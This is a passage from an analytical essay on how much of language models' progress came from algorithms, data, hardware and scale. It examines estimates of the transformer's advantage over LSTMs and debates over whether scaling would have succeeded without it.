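Sanderson and colleagues also used machine translation to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times. The lower figure comes from comparing an older model, at 7.7×10^19 operations, with the smaller of the two original transformers, at 3.3×10^18. The upper figure comes from comparing an ensemble with the larger transformer, and it probably overstates the gain because the ensemble's compute covers several networks.

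The estimated gain of 9.6 is probably too low for large models. The formula gives transformers the same percentage advantage in loss at every size, so the gain rises only from 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP to 9.6 at 10^25. It would count the extra advantage from a larger scaling exponent as steady annual progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested versions in which the exponents changed over time. These fitted almost as well as the preferred version, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

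They also found no clear slowdown after the transformer's release, and took this as evidence that the transformer was not the one pivotal advance. But if the transformer's advantage kept growing with compute, that growth would hide such a slowdown.

### Bias in the statistical estimates

Experiments in computer vision had suggested slower progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* recounts that Hernandez and Brown re-implemented open-source image networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months. Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to published vision results and estimated that the compute needed halved every 9 months, which would be a reduction of about 650-fold over the same seven years. The two studies used different models and levels of performance, so the difference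 may not be entirely due to statistical error.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes one way such statistical estimates can go wrong. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year. In practice some have better ones, and a laboratory can use small experiments to judge how good its algorithms are before deciding how much data and compute to use.

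The bias can go in either direction. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better algorithms let laboratories use less data, the estimate is too high. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill estimated 16.5% when data and hidden algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

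The fitted exponents suggest that the original estimate of the rate of progress was too high. Controlled experiments put the data exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate is the yearly improvement in loss divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset.

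Because the gain compounds, dividing its rate by nine would shrink a 22,000-fold gain over nine years to about threefold. Even in very small models, Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain than this from replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer, so the full correction can't be right, though a smaller one might be.

### Old and new data with old and new recipes

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm. An experiment published in September 2026 did this for the years 2019 to 2025 and also separated the effects of algorithms from those of data.

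For each year, the experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb comes from a far larger part of the web, filtered by a trained classifier to select pages likely to improve a model.

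They trained combinations of the two at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, including all 49 pairs at about 3×10^18. Every run used the same tokenizer and 2,048-token passages, and they looked for the best model size for each combination. They couldn't fairly compare losses between models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

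At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the 2019 data. The 2025 recipe had a gain of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe.

The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 pairs. But independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, whereas changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Either the improvements overlap, or they are worth less at the smaller budgets where the newest models match the old ones.

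The experiment also leaves out the two largest algorithmic gains in Gundlach and colleagues' account. It starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. It also uses the best model size for every combination, which removes the benefit of the Chinchilla correction. The results are good evidence that data mattered more than later refinements to the transformer, at least in small models, but they don't measure the value of the transformer itself.

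The ranking of datasets depended partly on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such documents don't help much with easy questions in everyday English. Recipes may also have scored lower because the experimenters tuned little besides the peak learning rate.

Larger models may gain less from careful filtering. A small model has little capacity, so poor pages take up room that better ones could use. A large model can absorb more poor text, and strict filtering may leave it with so little data that it must train on the same pages many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

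The experimenters think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all. Longer runs, larger models and bigger clusters run into exploding gradients, full memory and slow communication between chips. Mixture-of-experts, better placement of normalization and FlashAttention all ease such problems, but a run of 10^19 FLOP seldom encounters them. If the experimenters are right, some of these inventions did more to make large runs possible than to save compute, and a multiplier of 3.7 misses much of their value, though the experiment was too small to test this.

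### Mostly data or mostly scale

Before this experiment, the researcher Beren Millidge had argued that most "algorithmic progress" is really progress in data. According to Epoch AI, Millidge points to the switch from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and synthetic text, tailored to the tasks developers want models to do well. Developers also spend heavily on such data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had reached more than $1 billion in revenue.

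Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of this case. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute. This counts as a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency only if the compute for training BERT is excluded. Distillation takes little compute to reproduce an ability that a larger model already has, so it can explain rapid progress in small models more easily than progress at the frontier.

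Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that better data explains the 22,000-fold estimate, because the estimate used perplexity on fixed texts, which better training data improves only slightly. Following Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes attributes most of the estimated gain to the transformer's growing advantage and the Chinchilla correction.

Beyond those two changes, Byrnes puts all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at perhaps 10-fold, or about 30% a year. That total combines a factor of about 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for several refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2 for everything they left out. Byrnes, who disclaims any expertise in training language models, first put the total at 3 to 5 and raised it after readers listed innovations from DeepSeek and Moonshot that nobody had included.

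Ho's review treats both data and scale as important. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that the differences between their designs could explain such a large gain.

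Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Scale-dependent algorithms don't easily explain why models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher than those based on perplexity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They modelled the score of model m on benchmark b as

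score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the sigmoid function, which is also used in an LSTM's gates. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, so researchers can estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability. Epoch AI lists a main estimate of a 6-fold reduction a year from this work, and 10-fold and 20-fold from two alternative methods. The perplexity-based estimate was about 3-fold.

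If data matters a lot, rates should be higher, because developers choose data and post-training to improve the abilities that benchmarks test. Some of the difference may also come from tuning models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at other work.

### Why a GPT-2-level model became 600 times cheaper

Nanochat, a small project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of $73. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years.

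Byrnes suggests the following split. The last column gives each factor's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend, a 30% annual rise in the computation a dollar buys. The other three are plausible values that multiply to the right total, so the table shows only that Byrnes's account is possible.

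The crossed experiment is a rough check on Byrnes's split. Its gains from data and recipes, measured separately, multiply to 44, close to the 40 that Byrnes assigns to data and learning algorithms. But the gain from changing both together was 15, which would leave a factor of nearly 7 for better use of the chips, much more than Byrnes allows. The two comparisons used different benchmarks, and nobody has rerun nanochat with GPT-2's data or architecture to settle the split.

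### Compute at the frontier

Matching an old model more cheaply is a different achievement from building a better one, and compute plays a much larger part in the second. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning exam, with

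ln[y/(1 − y)] = constant + 0.79 log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer term measures what one company does better than others. By this formula, ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

Progress shared across developers over the period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Some differences between developers were larger. Microsoft was about 60 times as compute-efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. After controlling for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

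Yet the compute used for the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the shared gain. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, to compute, and 88% of that of the best late one, GPT-4.5. For small models from major developers, however, the compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to that fall.

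A developer's "secret sauce" may be largely data. Mertens and colleagues define the term to include high-quality datasets and the use of larger models as teachers, and Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text. As with DistilBERT, the compute for any teacher model doesn't count toward the student's total.

Nearly all large language models were already transformers by 2022, so the regression behind the 88% figure measures how much compute improves a transformer. It doesn't show that developers could have done nearly as well in 2025 with the methods of 2012 and enough chips. It also attributes to compute the benefit of any technique that made a larger run possible. If better normalization or a better optimizer let a developer use ten times as much compute without the run failing, the regression would count the resulting improvement as an effect of compute.

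### What a compute multiplier leaves out

Some of the most widely used inventions save time without reducing the number of operations in training. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, meaning essentially no saving, for multi-query attention, in which all of a layer's attention heads share one set of keys and values. But sharing them reduces memory use, which made a translation model's decoder, the part that writes the output, about 12 times faster. FlashAttention cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger test model from 484 minutes to 320.

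Their experiments also show how unstable small multipliers can be. They trained models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each and compared every change with the same baseline:

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
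| Sparse attention, which skips many earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the decline would continue. They conclude that progress could go on even if compute stopped growing. The gains in the small models support this, but they don't show how fast that progress would be.

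Progress on long context is harder to quantify. The memory needed for keys and values made long texts impractical for the original transformer. Multi-query attention reduced that memory but also lowered quality, and later designs recovered most of the loss. YaRN adapts a model trained on short texts to long ones with little extra training. Byrnes considers these advances probably very important but found no good way to quantify them. Tests on passages of 2,048 tokens would miss most of their value.

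Estimates of progress can miss work on hardware efficiency or count it twice. Suppose a developer's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, and buying more chips lowers this to 40% because the chips have to communicate more. If engineers then restore it to 60%, that is a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider sees only more compute at the same utilization. Someone who counts the 1.5-fold gain on top of that increase in compute counts part of the growth twice.

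Byrnes suspects that this inflates the 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. Published utilization figures have changed little. A reader of Byrnes's essay lists 30% for a 2019 test on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Keeping utilization steady as clusters grew still took a lot of engineering.

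Multipliers for methods that stabilize training have a similar problem, because researchers calculate them from runs that finish. A method that saves no compute in a successful run may still prevent an expensive run from failing halfway through.

Most of these estimates also exclude post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks, but they use much more compute each time someone runs them. Developers publish too little about how much compute they use for post-training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, its benefits depended on earlier growth in compute.

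## Whether scaling would have succeeded without the transformer

Nearly every large language model since 2018 has been a transformer, so statistics on published models can't show how far larger budgets would have taken the field without one. In late 2021, the writer Gwern Branwen and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued about this in the comments on an online debate over how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano had said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute. He did not accept the switch from LSTMs to transformers as a counterexample because he thought the effect was too small.

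Branwen objected that LSTMs stop making good use of compute at around 100 million parameters, citing measurements by Kaplan and colleagues and by Droppo and Elibol. Without transformers, Branwen argued, OpenAI might have put $10 million into a recurrent "GPRNN-3", seen disappointing results and stopped. Nobody would then have built the large models that followed GPT-3. There would probably have been no revival of MLPs either, since researchers came back to them by testing how much of a transformer they could remove.

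Christiano replied that nobody can observe this counterfactual "by simply looking", because it depends on what other researchers would have tried and how well it would have worked. Many researchers were already using attention with LSTMs when the transformer appeared. He asked whether Branwen was imagining that attention never caught on, or only that nobody thought of using it within a single text.

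The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted support Branwen's guess about a plain LSTM. An LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute, about 3×10^23 FLOP, would match the loss of a 2017-style transformer trained with about 6×10^20 FLOP, which is somewhat less than GPT-2 probably used. A developer who spent as much as GPT-3 cost and got a model weaker than GPT-2 might well have stopped scaling.

Researchers were interested in scaling language models before the transformer. Google researchers trained an LSTM with 1.04 billion parameters in 2016, and in January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues put mixture-of-experts layers with up to 137 billion parameters between LSTM layers. Most of the parameters in these models were in a vocabulary table or in experts, few of which were used for any given token, so the recurrent parts stayed fairly small. In April 2017, OpenAI trained an LSTM variant on 82 million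 Amazon reviews and found that it had learned to recognise sentiment without labels. ULMFiT and ELMo, two LSTM models from early 2018, showed that pretraining on plain text improved results on many language tasks. Without the transformer, there would therefore still have been some support for larger models, though perhaps not enough to justify $10 million training runs.

### No attention at all

Early translation networks squeezed the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which a second network turned into the translation. In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the second network go back to the source sentence for each word it wrote, using learned weights to determine which source words counted most. Their English–French score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.8 to 26.8.

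Other researchers were close to the idea of attention. Alex Graves used a soft window over the text in a handwriting generator in 2013. In October 2014, Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published the Neural Turing Machine, which looks up items in a memory by comparing their contents with a query. Facebook researchers published a related design, memory networks, the same month. Bahdanau later described attention as a nearly obvious idea that became practical once graphics chips were fast enough.

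An obvious idea can still go unused for a long time. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that store associations in rapidly changing weights. Researchers showed 30 years later that one version is mathematically equivalent to linear attention, but the idea had little influence in between. By 2014, though, several well-funded groups were working on translation with networks whose fixed-length memory clearly failed on long sentences. It is hard to believe that none of them would have found attention within another decade.

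Without the transformer, researchers would still have had alternatives to the LSTM. In December 2016, Yann Dauphin and colleagues at Facebook reported a perplexity of 37.2 on WikiText-103 with a gated convolutional network, compared with 48.7 for an earlier LSTM. Better-tuned recurrent networks later overtook the convolutional one, so the result does not prove that convolution scales better. But it does make the plain LSTM a poor stand-in for all the methods researchers could have used instead of attention.

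### Attention without an attention-only model

Suppose instead that researchers had kept attention as an addition to recurrent or convolutional networks. Christiano seems to have had this scenario in mind, and it requires far fewer changes to history.

Facebook's convolutional translation model, which Jonas Gehring and colleagues published in May 2017, came out five weeks before the transformer. It had residual connections, position encodings and attention to the source sentence in every decoder layer, and it could process all the words of a training sentence in parallel. The transformer paper compares the two on English–German:

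| Model | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with attention | 25.2 | 9.6×10^18 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3×10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3×10^19 |

The smaller transformer used about a third of the compute and scored two points higher, so the compute-equivalent gain must be more than 3, but the table doesn't show how much more. One reader who reanalysed the paper's results during the 2021 debate found speedups ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on the language pair and the models compared.

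Recurrent networks with attention improved quickly once researchers gave them as much care as the transformer. In April 2018, Mia Chen and colleagues at Google added multi-head attention, layer normalization and other techniques from recent models to an LSTM translation system. It outscored the transformer on both English–French and English–German. However, this was a test on sentences, which are short, and the system still had to process them one word at a time.

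Stephen Merity tested the idea on longer text in 2019, with the stated aim of showing that the field might have developed differently. Merity added a single attention head to an LSTM and trained the network on one graphics card in about a day. On a Wikipedia benchmark, attention lowered the four-layer LSTM's loss from 1.33 bits per character to 1.076. A 12-layer Transformer-XL of similar size scored 1.06. Merity's network also contained layer normalization and a wide feed-forward layer much like a transformer's, and it was too small to provide evidence about scaling exponents.

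These results make it likely that language models would have kept improving with attention as an add-on to recurrent or convolutional networks. Convolutional networks would have had an advantage over recurrent ones because they train in parallel. But neither has been shown to be a full substitute for the transformer, since nobody scaled them to GPT-3's size.

### The same idea some years later

The remaining possibility is that someone else would have built an attention-only model later. Most of its parts were public by the middle of 2016. Highway networks and ResNets, published within seven months of each other in 2015, had supplied the direct path between layers. In January 2016, Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues used attention within a single text inside an LSTM. In June, Ankur Parikh and colleagues built a model without recurrence for judging whether one sentence implies another, and it matched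 the best LSTM systems with almost ten times fewer parameters. Layer normalization followed in July.

The work of Parikh's team is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it looks, because one member, Jakob Uszkoreit, also co-wrote the transformer paper. Perhaps neither paper would have been written without him. The Facebook team, however, worked on neither paper and had already given up recurrence.

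Testing the idea also took little computing power. The transformer's developers trained their main models on eight graphics chips, the larger one for three and a half days. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips of that period. Dozens of groups could have afforded this. Forethought's argument that a growing advantage is hard to miss also applies here. Judging from the dates, a delay of one to three years seems more plausible than a decade, but no experiment can confirm this.

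### How long compute would have taken to catch up

If nobody had found the transformer or any substitute, developers could still have waited for larger budgets. With a compute-equivalent gain of f and budgets that grow g-fold a year, the wait in years is

t = ln f / ln g

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of the transformer's gain over a plain LSTM give these waits:

| Transformer to match | Gain | Budgets grow 4.1-fold a year | Budgets double each year | Spending stays flat |
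|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model of 2017 | 77 | 3.1 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |
| Typical model of 2023 | 352 | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 22 years |
| The same, with the best split of compute | 1,300 | 5.1 years | 10.3 years | 27 years |

The last column assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. The wait depends far more on the growth rate than on the exact gain. If the 352-fold gain is ten times too high or too low, the wait at 4.1-fold annual growth changes by only 1.6 years.

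The 4.2 years could be too short because the gap widens as compute grows. With exponents of 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, progress that takes transformers three years takes LSTMs four. For GPT-3, the curves imply a gain of about 4,000-fold and a wait of 5.9 years, which would put an equally good LSTM in the spring of 2026. GPT-3's developers split its compute inefficiently, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. Operation counts also leave out the effect of the LSTM's step-by-step training, which made it 38 times slower than a transformer in Stanić and colleagues' test. Larger LSTMs would use more of a chip's capacity, but probably not enough to remove the difference in speed.

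Funding is the bigger problem. Budgets grew 4.1-fold a year while larger models kept impressing people, and even then the enthusiasm came late. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, Branwen recalls that GPT-3's paper drew little attention and much scoffing, and that most deep learning researchers still had no interest in scaling. Notes added later describe ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment" that nobody inside or outside OpenAI predicted. Without the transformer, worse models might have reached that moment years later, and investors would have had less reason to fund the training runs in between.

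Branwen's 2022 essay, which is less bleak than the 2021 comments, argues that the field can make up for delays caused by the economy or by particular people, as long as hardware keeps improving in the meantime. But better hardware would make up only part of a delay. Over four years, budgets growing 4.1-fold a year rise about 280-fold, while the computation a dollar buys rises less than threefold. A field that started four years late would still have to increase its spending about 100-fold to catch up, although it could do so faster if the first results were striking.

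The estimate could also be much too long, because it assumes that researchers would have kept scaling the same LSTM. Several were already trying to eliminate its step-by-step training. James Bradbury and colleagues published the QRNN, which runs mostly in parallel, in November 2016. Eric Martin and Chris Cundy trained linear recurrent networks with a parallel scan in September 2017. Also in 2016, Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave a recurrent network a matrix memory. These three ideas are among the main ingredients of the recurrent networks that matched transformers' perplexity in the 2020s.

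The ConvNeXt experiment showed for vision that the ingredients of an architecture can be available without anyone having combined them. But without the transformer, the people who spent those years refining it would have been working on something else. The quasi-LSTM needed only about twice as many operations as a transformer to reach one level of perplexity, a gap that six months of growth in compute budgets would cover.

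### The case that architectures are interchangeable

People who argue that the transformer was replaceable usually start from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but the essay doesn't rank general methods against each other. An LSTM is as general in Sutton's sense as a transformer. Sutton has also questioned whether language models are a good example of the lesson, saying in a September 2025 interview that they rely heavily on human knowledge.

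Dario Amodei's "big blob of compute" hypothesis, from an internal document written in 2017, comes closer. It holds that clever techniques matter little compared with compute, the quantity and quality of data, length of training, an objective that can scale, and numerical conditions that let the computation proceed smoothly. In a 2023 interview, Amodei said that LSTMs obstruct the computation because they cut the model off from the distant past. In February 2026 he said he still held the 2017 view. On his account, the transformer removed an obstacle, and any other design that removed it should have worked.

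James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, went further in a 2023 essay. After training many image generators, Betker concluded that models trained long enough on the same dataset converge to nearly the same behaviour, whatever their architecture, and that the rest of the design serves to deliver compute efficiently. A commenter in beefman's thread *Were RNNs all we needed?* quotes François Chollet, the creator of the software library Keras, making a similar point. Chollet took the number of recent designs that roughly match transformers as proof that architectures "aren't fundamentally important" when a network is fitting a curve to data.

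Both arguments concern what happens with enough parameters and training. Two architectures can converge to the same behaviour even if one needs a thousand times the compute, but a developer with a fixed budget would see only the difference between them. The designs Chollet had in mind also came after 2017, from researchers who already had the transformer's performance as a target.

Branwen's later comments offer the most defensible version. He wrote that successful architectures all pass signals and gradients through without letting them explode or die out, and that their other differences stop mattering at scales the field has already reached. He added that he could replace most of what he knew about transformers with knowledge about RNNs or MLP-Mixers and lose little. This seems to conflict with his 2021 claim that nothing would have happened without transformers, and another commenter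 asked him at the time whether he had changed his mind. The two positions are compatible if many designs can work but the LSTM of 2017 was not among them.

The evidence from vision fits this well, but the evidence from language fits less well because retrieval from long texts depends on how much a network can store as well as on how well signals pass through it. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* suggested in 2022 that MLPs might do as well as attention at scale, but a later note similarly concedes that they remained "distinctly inferior" and that nobody used them in practice.

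### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* gives another reason to doubt that the transformer was interchangeable with other architectures. Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the chips and software of their day, and that good ideas can fail because they don't. Neural networks are an example. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

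Transformers suit graphics chips because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications that can run in parallel, although nobody designed the chips for them. LSTMs made up 29% of the neural-network work on Google's first AI chip, several times the share of convolutional networks. They were at a disadvantage in training, where their step-by-step computation left most of a parallel chip idle.

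Hooker's argument therefore supports the view that architectures were interchangeable in principle but not in practice. With the chips of 2017, only an architecture that could train in parallel had a chance of using a large training budget. Recurrent networks might have scaled first on hardware that ran long chains of small steps quickly. Software also affects which architectures can scale, since the parallel scan existed for decades before anyone wrote the programs that made it fast for language models.

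Researchers also concentrate on methods that have succeeded, which makes those methods look more necessary than they were. Llion Jones, who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", said in October 2025 that he was cutting back his work on transformers because so many researchers were working on them that the field might be missing the next advance. If he is right, proven alternatives are scarce partly because few people have worked on them.

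### Forecasts from hardware alone

A forecaster who accepts Branwen's 2021 argument can use hardware trends only to find the earliest date when a given level of AI becomes possible. Progress might stall below that level for years, then jump when someone finds an architecture that can use the accumulated hardware, with longer stalls leading to larger jumps.

If Christiano is right, hardware forecasts are more useful. When thousands of people are looking for improvements, someone will usually find a workable method soon after the compute it needs becomes affordable, and many small gains will average out to a steady rate of progress. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 debate, argued that progress in past technologies, including those in computer science, has been smooth enough for this to be a good first approximation. The approximation works less well if only a few people are pursuing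 the approach that turns out to matter, as was the case with scaling language models in 2019.

If Betker and Chollet are right, a forecaster should track data along with compute and can mostly ignore architecture. Hooker's account implies that a forecaster should extrapolate the total number of operations only if chips can perform them in the order an algorithm needs.

A delay of three to five years would hardly matter for Moravec's prediction of suitable hardware in the 2020s, which was never that precise, but a delay of twenty years would. The difference between the two delays in the table comes almost entirely from whether people keep paying for larger models after disappointing results, which can't be predicted from trends in chip performance.
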